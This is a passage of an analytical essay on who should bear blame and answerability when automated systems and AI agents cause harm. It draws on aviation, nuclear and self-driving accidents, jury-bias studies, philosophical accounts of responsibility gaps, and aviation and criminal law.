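People's sense of responsibility seems to have depended on whether they had any choice at all, rather than on how much choice they had as measured by entropy. Entropy falls from about 2.6 bits for a choice among six equally likely actions to 2 bits for four and 1 bit for two, but people's sense of responsibility didn't fall at each step.

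Nobody could have prevented the tenth crash, but people who had two or more actions to choose from still felt more responsible for it than people who had one, perhaps because they could imagine that another action would have worked. Faas and colleagues warn designers against leaving operators with "pseudo-choices", options that could not fix the problem. Their experiment suggests that such options could make operators feel responsible for an outcome they couldn't control.

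In this task, the AI made the drone measurably safer only when it left participants a single action to accept or reject. Those participants made better and faster decisions in the first nine emergencies than everyone else, and they rejected the AI's choice in 22 of about 700 decisions. Removing two or four of the six actions produced no significant improvement.

It is hard to know how far this applies to real operators, because the participants were online volunteers with little or no experience of flying drones, and a crash had no consequences for them. They also rated their own responsibility, which an employer or a victim's family may rate differently. The statement about being "responsible" was meant to measure moral responsibility, but participants could easily have thought it was about causation. The paper is also inconsistent about the AI's responsibility. According to the abstract,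 these ratings did not change between groups, but the results include a significant difference between the group with one action and the group with six.

### The moral crumple zone

An operator who feels little responsibility for an accident may still be blamed for it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that after an accident with a complex automated system, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even if that person had limited control over what the system did. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

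One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and let cooling water escape. The control room had no direct gauge for an important water level, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers reported human error as the cause. A presidential commission called for better control-room design, but it also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures".

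The operators did make the accident worse, but Elish objects that "human error" nearly always means an error by the operator. The people who designed a control room without the right gauge also made an error, as did the managers who had put up with clogged filters for weeks.

### Air France 447

Elish's other main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measured the Airbus A330's airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected because it had no reliable speed reading. The flight computers also switched to a mode that no longer stopped the pilots from stalling the aircraft.

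One of the two junior pilots at the controls pulled back on his stick, raising the nose. Recovering from a stall requires lowering the nose, but he kept raising it. His colleague tried to take over, and at one point one of them pushed forward while the other pulled back. The sticks on this aircraft do not move together, so neither could feel what the other was doing.

The warnings then became misleading. The angle of attack should have been around 3 degrees, and the aircraft would stall at about 10. When the angle reached 41 degrees, the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

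French investigators of the Air France Flight 447 crash concluded that frozen pitot tubes had started the sequence of events and that the crew's responses had ultimately led to the crash. They also listed training and feedback from the aircraft's systems among the causes. Elish found that American news reports concentrated on the pilots. CNN reported that the pilots "did not know how to react", and mentioned only in the second half of its report that Airbus already knew the tubes could ice up and had begun to replace them. This aircraft still had the old tubes.

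She also argues that the way regulators certify autopilots can shift blame onto pilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, and no certificate covers how well the two work together. If an accident arises from their interaction, the autopilot has still met its standard, and by that standard only the pilot can have failed.

This explains how blame could be misplaced, but it doesn't show that it was misplaced here. Elish herself writes that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover from the stall. They had far more information than the operators at Three Mile Island, who couldn't see the water level. To show that the pilots received too much blame, one would need to establish how much they deserved as well as how much they received.

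An airline could gather some of the evidence by testing other crews with the same training in a simulator, freezing the pitot tubes without warning and reproducing the same alarms. If most of the crews lost the aircraft, that would suggest the fault lay mainly in the training and the cockpit, because replacing Flight 447's pilots with others would not have helped. If nearly all of them recovered, it would be much harder to say that Flight 447's crew had been in an impossible position.

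Measuring how much blame the pilots received also takes more than a few headlines. A researcher could take all the coverage over several years and count how often it named the pilots, the airline, Airbus and the regulators as causes. It would also help to know whether readers who learned about the tubes and the stall warning blamed the pilots any less. A reader could blame the airline for failing to prepare the crew without blaming the crew any less for flying badly.

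Elish accepts that operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a computerised radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. The accidents happened when a technician typed a series of commands quickly. The machine delivered radiation but indicated that it had not, so the technician gave the dose again. The *New York Times* blamed a "Computer Mistake" in a headline, and patients and families sued the manufacturer.

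She suggests some reasons for the difference. The Therac-25 accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, after investigators had found the software fault. The technicians' only sign that anything was wrong was that patients reported pain. The machine had also plainly failed to do what its makers intended, whereas the autopilot on Flight 447 disconnected as designed. If she is right, operators are most at risk of unfair blame just after a sudden, well-publicised accident in which every part of the machine met its specification.

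### Whom potential jurors blame

Elish's examples are all accidents she selected. In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery objects that this evidence is anecdotal and tests the idea on jury-eligible Americans, using cases in which a machine passes a task to a person (a "handoff") and something then goes wrong.

In his first study, 30 people read about 16 accidents involving a car that drove itself until it told the human driver to take over. The accidents differed in how much recent practice the driver had, how hard the situation was and how long after the handoff the crash occurred. Participants rated who was at fault in each accident on a scale from 0 (definitely the driver) to 100 (definitely the AI), with 50 meaning both were equally at fault.

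The average rating was 12.5, and the average for each of the 16 accidents was below 28. Avery repeated the study with new participants and replaced the AI at the top of the scale with its developers or the company that created it. Drivers still got most of the blame. The results were much the same when he asked another 35 people about cause, blame and legal liability instead of fault.

His next study was set in a courtroom. Participants read about a judge who followed a recommendation to set bail at $40,000 for a young Black man, when $5,000 would have been more usual. The man could not pay and spent a long time in jail before the charges were dropped. Auditors later thought that racial bias might explain the decision. Half of the participants read that the recommendation came from an AI, and the other half read that it came from a human expert.

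| Case | Participants | Average score (0 = human operator, 50 = equal fault) |
|---|---|---|
| Driver or the car's AI | 30 | 12.5 |
| Driver or the AI's developers | 30 | 12.5 |
| Driver or the company that created the AI | 30 | 15.4 |
| Judge or the AI that advised on bail | 65 | 37.6 |
| Judge or the human expert who advised on bail | 65 | 46.8 |
| Judge or AI (repeat of the study) | 40 | 38.3 |
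| Judge or AI, after reading about handoffs | 40 | 49.4 |

Avery calls the pattern "fumble bias" and thinks it happens because people look for someone capable of acting morally and do not see a machine that way. In the bail study, participants gave the judge and the human expert much higher ratings for moral capacity than they gave the AI, and whoever was rated higher tended to get more of the blame. Avery's explanation differs from Elish's, since jurors have no obvious reason to protect the reputation of a self-driving car.

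The car studies produced the largest numbers, but they are not the best evidence of bias. A score of 50 is correct only if the driver and the AI were equally at fault. In some of the stories, the person had been driving for half an hour or more before the crash, so it is reasonable to hold them mainly responsible. Participants also read that the AI had performed well in tests and on the road. Stronger evidence of bias is that drivers got most of the blame even when the crash came moments after the handoff, although each study had only about 30 participants.

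The bail study is better because it compares an AI adviser with a human one. Both groups read that the judge was ultimately responsible and had to review every case, so that instruction can't explain the difference between them. Blame shifted about nine points towards the judge when the adviser was an AI. This effect is fairly small, and it could mean that people blamed the AI too little without necessarily blaming the judge too much. The study did not ask about the people who built or bought the AI, who might have received the blame that the AI did not.

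The final row of the table shows that people can change their minds. When participants read that handoffs set up the person receiving them to fail, they divided the fault almost equally between the judge and the AI. But the text was very one-sided, and in a trial the other side's lawyers would bring their own expert to argue the opposite.

Avery's results support the core of Elish's idea, that people are quick to blame the human nearest to a machine's failure, but they do not show that this happens everywhere. After the Therac-25 accidents, blame went to the machine and its maker. Faas and colleagues report that people in the drone experiment who had a choice of actions saw responsibility for the crash as shared among themselves, the AI and its developer. These people were judging themselves, and the dairy study suggests that people are easier on themselves than on others. But the drone's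 operators also knew from experience how little they could do, while Avery's participants only read a short description of the driver's position.

### Who answers for an AI agent's mistake

A driver and a judge are easy to identify. In an office, several people may have a connection with an AI agent, and none of them may have been watching when it made its mistake. Entrepreneur's *Who’s at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* covers a 2026 survey by researchers at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, who asked more than 1,000 business leaders who is responsible when an AI system makes a consequential error. Their answers were split as follows:

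| Who is responsible | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| The employee using the AI | About a quarter |
| That employee's manager | About a quarter |
| The company's risk team | About a quarter |
| The company that sold the AI | About 10% |
| Not sure | About 10% |

Entrepreneur also gives an example of such an error, from a vice president at a company that sells employee-monitoring software. A worker at a large American retailer used AI to automate customer emails. Because of a mistake in the instructions, the AI sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 people in under six hours.

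In that case the worker's contribution is fairly clear, since the worker wrote the instructions. But someone else presumably gave the AI access to the customer list, and nobody set it to stop after the first hundred messages. A manager and a risk team could each truthfully say they had not written the instructions, and the worker could say that nobody had set a limit.

Only about a quarter of respondents chose the employee using the AI, so the survey doesn't show that managers favour blaming the operator. Roughly three-quarters placed responsibility somewhere inside the company using the AI, and few chose the vendor. The question doesn't make clear whether respondents were thinking about who caused the error, who deserved blame or who would have to deal with it, which may explain some of the disagreement. Even so, an employee who starts using an agent can't count on the manager and the risk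 team agreeing on who will answer for it.

What a company calls its AI may also affect this. HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* describes an experiment with about 1,200 managers and executives, mostly in the United States. Each had 20 minutes to review five documents that contained deliberate errors. One group believed the documents came from an AI tool they had used, another from an AI employee named ALEX-3 who reported to them, and a third from a human employee named Alex.

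According to PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn’t Answer to Anyone*, managers caught fewer mistakes when the AI had a job title. Those who believed an AI employee had written the documents were 44 percent more likely than other managers to pass the work on for further review instead of checking it themselves. One participant described colleagues who said "Kevin made a mistake" whenever their AI system got something wrong.

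Avery's explanation would fit this behaviour. If people hold back from blaming machines because machines don't seem like moral agents, giving a machine a name and a place on the staff list could make them less reluctant. The experiment didn't test that directly, and a manager may pass on a document for other reasons, such as not knowing how far to trust its author. Wiles, one of the researchers, points out that the organisation will still hold a person responsible for what the agent does. Managers who have got used to blaming Kevin may therefore check less of the work they will have to answer for.

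## Whether it is fair to hold the operator answerable

People readily blame the human nearest to a machine's failure, but that person may not deserve it. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, applied two old conditions for responsibility to people who make and use machines. Andreas Matthias, a programmer who became a philosopher, wrote that a person is responsible for an action only if they know the particular facts surrounding it and can freely choose among suitable alternatives. These are the knowledge condition and the control condition, and they lead to an argument against blaming operators:

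1. It is fair to blame a person for an outcome only if the person had adequate control over it.
2. It is fair to blame a person for an outcome only if the person could reasonably have known that it might happen and how to prevent it.
3. People who operate machines often lack control, knowledge or both.
4. Therefore, it is often unfair to blame operators for what machines do.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one premise. The conclusion applies only to blame, and an operator who deserves no blame might still owe somebody an explanation or money.

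### What counts as control

An operator can be present and able to intervene without having adequate control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that a person may be able to influence one part of a system but not the parts that matter more morally. The person may also have too little information or too few options, as when the job is to press a button whenever a light comes on. Even someone whose actions make a real difference can lack adequate control if they are psychologically unable to respond as the situation requires or cannot tell what the system is capable of.

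If the officer on watch runs a ship aground while the captain is asleep, the captain has to answer for it, and few people find this unfair. This is not a counterexample to the first premise, because the captain had control before the accident. The captain chose who would stand watch, gave orders about when to wake the captain, and could have stayed on the bridge in a narrow channel. An employee assigned to watch an AI agent has often chosen neither the agent nor its permissions, and so lacked even this earlier control.

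Another objection is that operators accept their jobs, along with the pay and the training. Matthias thought people normally become responsible for machines in this way. The manual describes what the machine will do, so the operator can control it. By using the machine as the manual describes, the operator accepts responsibility for the consequences. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

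On this account, operators accept responsibility only for what they could learn about the machine. Pilots who flew the 737 MAX before the first crash had accepted the job, but they could not have accepted responsibility for countering MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals. Acceptance also means little if the operator had no real chance to refuse. The Post Office installed Horizon in every branch, so a subpostmaster who distrusted it could hardly avoid using it without giving up the branch.

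Even informed and voluntary acceptance of a risk does not justify blame. People can agree to pay for damage they did not cause, as insurers do, and it is then fair to make them pay. But agreeing to pay does not make a careful person careless, so a well-paid operator who knowingly took on a risk might owe compensation without deserving blame.

A more practical objection is that accountability makes people careful. Some reviewers would probably stop reading if they knew that nobody would blame them for a bad payment. This is a good reason to blame reviewers who could have caught the error, but a penalty doesn't help a reviewer who can't tell good outputs from bad ones. It might still do some good by making operators complain about the job or leave it, but penalising the company would be simpler because the company can change the job directly. Threatening to punish a reviewer's brother might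 also make the reviewer more careful, but it would be unfair, so the usefulness of a threat doesn't show that it is fair.

### What the operator could have known

Ignorance is an excuse only if the person could not reasonably have avoided it. A driver who never opened a two-page manual cannot complain that nobody explained the car's limits. The second premise allows for this, because it concerns what the operator could have known.

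A harder objection is that people are often responsible for harm they could not have predicted in detail. The owner of a dog that has snapped at visitors should keep it on a lead, even without knowing whom it will bite. Similarly, a user who knows that an agent sometimes deletes the wrong files knows enough to keep a backup.

Matthias set a stricter standard. He imagined a lift system that learns from the traffic in an office building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which causes a large financial loss. The manufacturer might know that 97 percent of its lifts work within 1 percent of their best performance, but Matthias thought this figure did not help decide who was responsible, because it could not rule out an error.

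It seems too strict to hold people responsible only if they could have ruled out the machine's errors. Nobody can rule out failures in brakes or medicines either, but we still blame a company that sells them when it knows they fail too often. A person who knows the failure rate can be responsible for taking the risk, provided they could have refused or reduced it.

An operator who reviews an agent's outputs often does not know its failure rate. A reviewer who reads a notice that "AI can make mistakes" learns that some outputs will be wrong, but not how many or in what way. The deployer can count the agent's errors over thousands of outputs and share the results. If it does not, the reviewer's ignorance is mostly the deployer's fault.

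### Operators who have both

Some operators do have the time, the knowledge and a working override. Suppose an AI agent writes a ten-line change to a program. The programmer assigned to review it has a free afternoon, understands the code and can reject the change with one click. If the programmer approves the change without reading it and it takes down a customer's website, it is fair to blame the programmer, even though the agent wrote the change.

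Operators can also give up control they once had. A user who chooses to turn off an agent's permission requests can't later use the lack of requests as an excuse. But turning them off is more excusable after 300 requests in a session than after three.

The drivers on the Volvo test track are harder to judge. The 16 who crashed despite their training seem to have had both control and knowledge, but half an hour in a car that drove itself without trouble may have left them unable to react in time. Mild blame may be fair, since other drivers with the same training coped. A manufacturer with these results would have less excuse for putting the same car on the road, because it would have good reason to expect that some customers would fail, even if it did not know which ones.

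The third premise is therefore plausible for jobs where errors are hard to see and the operator has little time to catch them, but it is not true of operators in general.

### Answering without being at fault

Suppose an operator deserves no blame. The person who was harmed may still want to hear from them, and Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that the operator can owe them an answer. Maximilian Kiener, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, calls this strict moral answerability. On his view, a person is answerable for a harm if two things are true:

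- The person caused the harm or contributed to it.
- The person already had an obligation to guard against that type of harm.

"Strict" means the person need not have been at fault. Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver hits and kills a child despite having done everything a careful driver should. The driver caused the death, and everyone who drives has an obligation to guard against hitting people. He therefore has to answer to the child's parents if they ask him to.

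The lorry driver can answer briefly, either by explaining that he took every precaution and could not have stopped in time, or by acknowledging his part and apologising. He can avoid blame by showing that he took care, but he still has to answer. Strict liability in law is different because it applies even to someone who can show that they took care.

Kiener builds on an idea from the philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason does not disappear when somebody fails to act on it. A parent who had reason to take the children to the beach today, but did not, now has reason to take them tomorrow or make it up to them another way. The lorry driver had reason not to hit anyone. He cannot undo the death, so he should do the next best thing and answer to the family, which recognises that they have a claim on him. Dismissing the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him would disrespect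 them, and so harm them further.

Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what the driver owes, and does not claim to have proved it. A critic could agree that the driver ought to speak to the parents, but attribute this to ordinary decency, which would not give them a right to demand it. The philosopher David Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident does not reflect the driver's judgement and gives him no reason to decide differently in future. Kiener thinks that even parents who already know the driver was careful are entitled to hear it from him, which would mean that answering does more than supply information.

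The lorry driver's own driving killed the child, but most operators are supervisors, who usually contribute to harm by failing to stop a machine. Kiener includes users among the people who can contribute to an accident, but sets aside the general problem of responsibility for omissions. If a reviewer could have blocked a payment and did not, it seems natural to call that a contribution. It is hard to see what the reviewer contributed if they could not have blocked the payment and had not started the agent. Kiener makes a similar exception for the designer of a faulty backup system that would have caused the same crash but never operated. An operator who only supervises therefore needs some control to be answerable for the harm, even though nobody has to show fault.

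### Who had the chance to take precautions

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies strict answerability to people who use AI agents. The paper's main example is the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of emails and meeting requests an hour. She can't check each action without losing the agent's benefit, so she sets its rules beforehand and inspects its work afterwards.

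Suppose an operator's agent exposes a colleague's confidential draft, though nothing in its earlier behaviour suggested it would. Shoemaker would object that the operator is not answerable, because she had no opportunity at the time to respond to the reasons against what the agent did. Baum and colleagues reply that she had an earlier opportunity, when she could take precautions against that type of harm. She can therefore owe the colleague an answer even if her precautions were good.

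Her answer may show that she deserves no blame, by giving either a justification or an excuse. If the agent has been declining students' requests for supervision, she might justify this by showing that more urgent work rightly came first. Or she might admit that her rules should have given students priority, but offer the excuse that she could not reasonably have known about this gap. If she has neither a justification nor an excuse, she may deserve blame.

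The head of the research group decided to use the agent, wrote its rules and can change them, so she is the deployer as well as the operator. A junior employee may be only the operator. Suppose a company buys an agent that pays invoices. The company's technical staff set the permissions, a manager sets the number of payments to review per hour, and a junior clerk approves or rejects each one. The clerk can read the guidance, ask for training and report suspicious patterns, but can't lower the agent's spending limit or hire a second reviewer.

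If people are answerable because they had an earlier chance to take precautions, the clerk should answer only for the precautions a clerk could take. The company and its managers should answer for the spending limit and the workload. They cannot give the clerk a chance to prevent incorrect payments by writing "responsible for preventing incorrect payments" into the job description.

Even if the clerk could always have resigned, as a manager might say, that would only have spared the clerk from having to answer. It would not have protected anyone from a wrong payment, because the next clerk would have had the same job.

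Baum and colleagues allow for this division. They say the deployer has a separate duty to assign a competent overseer, and the provider has a duty to supply a system that people can oversee. They also recognise that an employer may limit the rules a user can give an agent. If nobody can oversee a system properly, they think it is right to delay using it, a decision that a junior clerk has no power to make.

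### Whether machines leave nobody to blame

Matthias thought that neither the operator nor the manufacturer was responsible for some harms, and he called this the responsibility gap. In traditional programming, someone writes every instruction and can inspect and correct it. The designer of a neural network, a program that learns from examples, can't read what it has learned in the same way. If the machine keeps learning while in use, its behaviour also depends on what happens after it leaves the factory. Such a machine has to make mistakes to learn, so its designer has to allow them.

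When a designer loses control of a machine, the operator does not necessarily gain it. Matthias considered supervision impossible when a machine has better information than its operator or works too fast, as a program directing 16 lifts in a 90-floor building might. He also discussed a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available. Requiring a pathologist to check each diagnosis would defeat the program's purpose.

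Sometimes a harm is nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth loses a Mars rover in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, society accepts the accident and bears the cost. Matthias worried that harms without a responsible person would become common, since people would be unwilling to give up learning machines.

Matthias moves too quickly from the harmful action to the conclusion that nobody is to blame. The lift's manufacturer could not have predicted one executive's delay, but someone decided to sell a lift that learns by trial and error, and someone else decided to install it. Matthias conceded in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers. According to The Irish Times (2023), he later thought that closing the responsibility gap meant tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

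The chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem. Kiener argues that harm from AI tends to leave too many people responsible. In one of his examples, a self-driving car speeds up because its software mistakes a brief break in the fog for a clear road. It then skids because its owner has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, so the software's engineer and the car's owner are both answerable for it, and neither's answerability reduces the other's.

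A real accident could also involve testers, regulators, interface designers and executives. Kiener argues that it is impractical to make everyone answer, but arbitrary and unjust to single out a few. An inquiry that questions only the operator is therefore unfair to the operator, even if the operator does owe an answer. Elish's moral crumple zone is an example. Kiener suggests that people could volunteer to answer, which would allow others to hold them to it without choosing them arbitrarily. A deployer could volunteer before it puts an agent to work. If it pressed its most junior employee to volunteer instead, the injustice would remain.

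Whether strict answerability closes the gap depends partly on whether a responsible person is someone it is appropriate to resent or someone who owes an answer. Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that the debate repeats an older one about reactive attitudes, such as resentment and blame. When a harm follows from many careful decisions, there may be nobody it is appropriate to resent but a dozen people who owe an answer. Kiener challenges those who still see a gap to explain why we would need blame once victims could reliably get answers. A grieving family may need somebody to blame, and might say that explanations are no substitute for justice, even when nobody did wrong.

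In *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, Khomkhunsorn argues that AI creates no gap in culpability, but does create gaps in accountability and in active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm beforehand. The Horizon scandal shows that nobody may explain what happened even when there are people to blame. Some employees knew that Horizon could produce false losses, so it might be fair to blame them, but for years subpostmasters could not get an explanation of their shortfalls.

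### Designing for meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want designers to prevent the gap from arising. The idea of "meaningful human control" came from debates about autonomous weapons, in which many people agreed that humans should keep such control but nobody had a detailed theory of what it was. The two philosophers adapted a theory by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, on which people are responsible for actions that come from their own way of making decisions, as long as it responds to reasons. They propose two conditions that an autonomous system must meet:

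- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- Tracing: it is always possible to trace what the system did to at least one person involved in designing or operating it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add that this person must have a proper moral and technical understanding of the system.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues explain tracking by comparing it to a thermometer. The mercury tracks temperature because it rises and falls with it, but it does not track humidity because a change in humidity alone does not move it. A company could test an agent that pays invoices by removing the record that some goods had arrived. If the agent then withholds payment, it is tracking the company's reason for paying, which is that it received the goods. If it pays any invoice in the right format, it is not tracking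 that reason, even if it copies the bank details accurately.

Someone other than the operator can satisfy the tracing condition, so the condition does not protect the operator in particular. An engineer at the manufacturer may understand the system well enough to satisfy it, while the clerk who approves the payments understands very little. It would then be fair to hold the engineer responsible, but not the clerk. A company that claims to have meaningful human control should therefore be able to say which human has it.

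### Gaps that might be welcome

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) argues that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. He is concerned with tragic choices, in which something morally important is lost whatever a person decides. People cope by persuading themselves that the choice was not tragic, by leaving it to someone else, or by making it and living with the psychological consequences. Danaher thinks that delegating such a choice to a machine could do less harm than these ways of coping, but only if we accept that some responsibility gaps are good.

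Suppose a hospital has one intensive-care bed and two patients who will probably die without it. If a program chooses between them, no nurse has to live with having condemned someone. Blaming the nurse on duty would achieve nothing, since one patient would probably have died either way.

This attractive argument for sparing operators covers few of the cases in which they get blamed. Sending 18,000 false refund messages was a mistake, because there was an obviously better option. An organisation could also disguise its failures as tragic choices. If the hospital has only one bed because its managers closed the others to save money, the patients' families should be able to question the managers. A reviewer in Jotwell, who had previously argued for closing accountability gaps in areas such as autonomous weapons, welcomed Danaher's challenge but noted that he tends to focus more on moral responsibility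 than on legal liability.

### Four people who supervise prescriptions

*Responsibility assignment won't solve the moral issues of artificial intelligence* (2022) expresses doubt that "responsibility" is a good tool for these problems at all, because it obscures the complexity of moral situations. The paper recommends a more varied moral vocabulary. For operators, it helps to ask separately whether they should have to explain, compensate, accept blame or be punished.

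Suppose four clinics use the same AI agent to renew prescriptions, and each has named an employee as the agent's supervisor. At each clinic, the agent renews a patient's drug at four times the previous dose, and the patient spends a week in hospital.

- Asha has control and knowledge. She reviews 20 renewals a day, sees the old and new doses side by side, and can cancel any renewal. She approved this one without reading it because she wanted to go home.
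- Ben has knowledge but no control. He noticed the wrong dose at once, but only the software company can cancel a renewal. He phoned the company and then the pharmacy, but the patient had already collected the drug.
- Chloe has control but no knowledge. She can cancel any renewal, but her screen shows only the new dose, which would be normal for some patients. She has no access to their earlier prescriptions.
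- Dev has neither. The agent sends 600 renewals an hour straight to pharmacies, and he receives a list at the end of the day.

| Supervisor | Explain to the patient? | Pay compensation personally? | Accept blame? | Suffer punishment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Yes | At most a small share | Yes | Yes, in proportion to her carelessness |
| Ben | Yes, what he saw and did | No | No | No |
| Chloe | Yes, but the clinic must explain the screen | No | No, unless she could have found the old dose | No, with the same exception |
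| Dev | Only his own part | No | No | No |

All four patients should receive compensation, and it is fairest for the clinics or the software company to pay most of it. They chose or built the system and profit from it, while one careless minute can cause a loss many times an employee's salary. Asha's carelessness is a reason for her to contribute something, but the clinic could have predicted that some staff would have bad days.

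Asha's punishment should depend on how careless she was. A colleague who approved a correct renewal without reading it was just as careless, and was lucky that no patient went to hospital. If managers said nothing even though they knew everyone skipped the checks, it would be unfair to dismiss only Asha.

Ben did what he could on the day, so his explanation is closer to a witness's account than to an answer for the harm. But if he had known for weeks that the agent was getting doses wrong and had told nobody, some blame would be fair, because he would have missed an earlier chance to protect the patient.

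Chloe may say that she could not have recognised the error. The clinic might reply that she knew her screen didn't show the old dose and could have rejected the renewal. But her screen didn't show it for any patient, so by that reasoning she should have rejected every renewal and left people without their medicine. The clinic's reply is stronger if the dose looked high and a two-minute phone call would have settled the matter, because then she could have found out what she needed to know, and her position is closer to Asha's.

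Dev's supervision made no difference to what happened. He can tell the patient when he received the list, but the patient needs to hear from the people who decided that an end-of-day list counted as supervision. If Dev signed a statement that he had checked every renewal, it is fair to blame him for signing it. If the clinic would have stopped using the agent had he not signed, it might also be fair to blame him in part for the overdose. If his manager told him to sign or lose his job, the manager deserves more of that blame than Dev.

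## How law assigns responsibility for what machines do

Courts and legislatures have to decide who explains what a machine did, who pays for it and who is punished, and they do not always choose the same person for all three. An airline captain using autopilot, a Tesla driver using Autopilot and a person in a self-driving car in Britain may all sit at the controls while a machine steers, but the law treats each differently.

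### Operators who answer for the machine

The American pilot-in-command rule, in the eCFR, makes the pilot both directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft and "the final authority" on it. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break any of the general flight rules as far as the emergency demands. The FAA can ask for a written report afterwards.

A captain who distrusts the autopilot can disconnect it without asking the airline. Few people who supervise other machines have that much power. For example, a clerk may be able to reject one invoice from a payment agent he distrusts, but would probably need a manager's permission to switch the agent off for the afternoon.

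The rule is so short that others have had to work out what it means. Speciale and Venhuizen note in *The Pilot in Command and the FARs* that the regulations often don't specify who is in command when there is more than one pilot in the cockpit. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) hears appeals from pilots the FAA has penalised. In its 1992 decision in *Administrator v. Fay and Takacs*, it ruled that a captain escapes a penalty for a colleague's mistake only if the task was the colleague's, the captain had no duty or ability to check it, and the captain had no reason to doubt it.

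The decision was about relying on people, but the same test would make sense for relying on machines. Before the first 737 MAX crash, captains could not check the sensor reading MCAS was using and had no reason to doubt a function they had never heard of.

A captain is directly responsible for a flight but does not have to pay for everything that goes wrong on it. Under the Montreal Convention, which covers most international flights, the airline compensates injured passengers and the families of those who die. For losses up to 151,880 special drawing rights (roughly $200,000) per passenger, the airline can't avoid paying by showing that it took care.

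### The death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car. Her job was to watch the road and the system, keep her hands close to the wheel, and take over in an emergency.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the final seconds.

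| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The system detected Herzberg but classified her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car came out of a curve, which put Herzberg where an attentive driver would normally look |
| About 2 | Full braking by this point would have stopped the car in time |
| 1.2 | The system determined that a collision was imminent, but did not brake |
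| About 1 | Vasquez looked up |
| 0.02 | Vasquez began to steer |

Vasquez had streamed a television show throughout the trip and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. Earlier, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data did not support this. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

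The system detected Herzberg early enough but kept changing its classification of her. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not predict that she would cross in front of the car. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and their safety drivers had sometimes encountered people doing this.

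Uber had also removed several protections that might have helped:

- It disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking, because the radars might have interfered with each other.
- It made its system wait one second before braking hard, to avoid reacting to false alarms. If hard braking could no longer prevent the crash after that second, the system did not use it to reduce the impact.
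- About five months before the crash, it cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.
- It had cameras pointing at the safety drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the video.

The NTSB gave Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of safety drivers and failure to deal with their complacency. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

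The NTSB does not assign legal fault, and American law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. In March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney, who took the case because the local prosecutor had a conflict of interest, found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser crime, and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, for an undisclosed amount.

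Vasquez seems to have deserved some blame. She knew what her job was, had a clear view of the road and could have braked. But the NTSB also described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, and Uber could have discovered it by watching its own videos. After the crash, Uber made two changes that Vasquez could not have made herself: it put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that alerted a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds.

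Nobody else was convicted. A prosecutor can fairly easily charge a driver who wasn't watching the road with an existing crime. It is harder to prosecute a series of decisions about software, staffing and supervision, made by different people, none of which would have killed anyone on its own. The case therefore fits Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone, even though the operator was at fault.

### A jury that divided the fault

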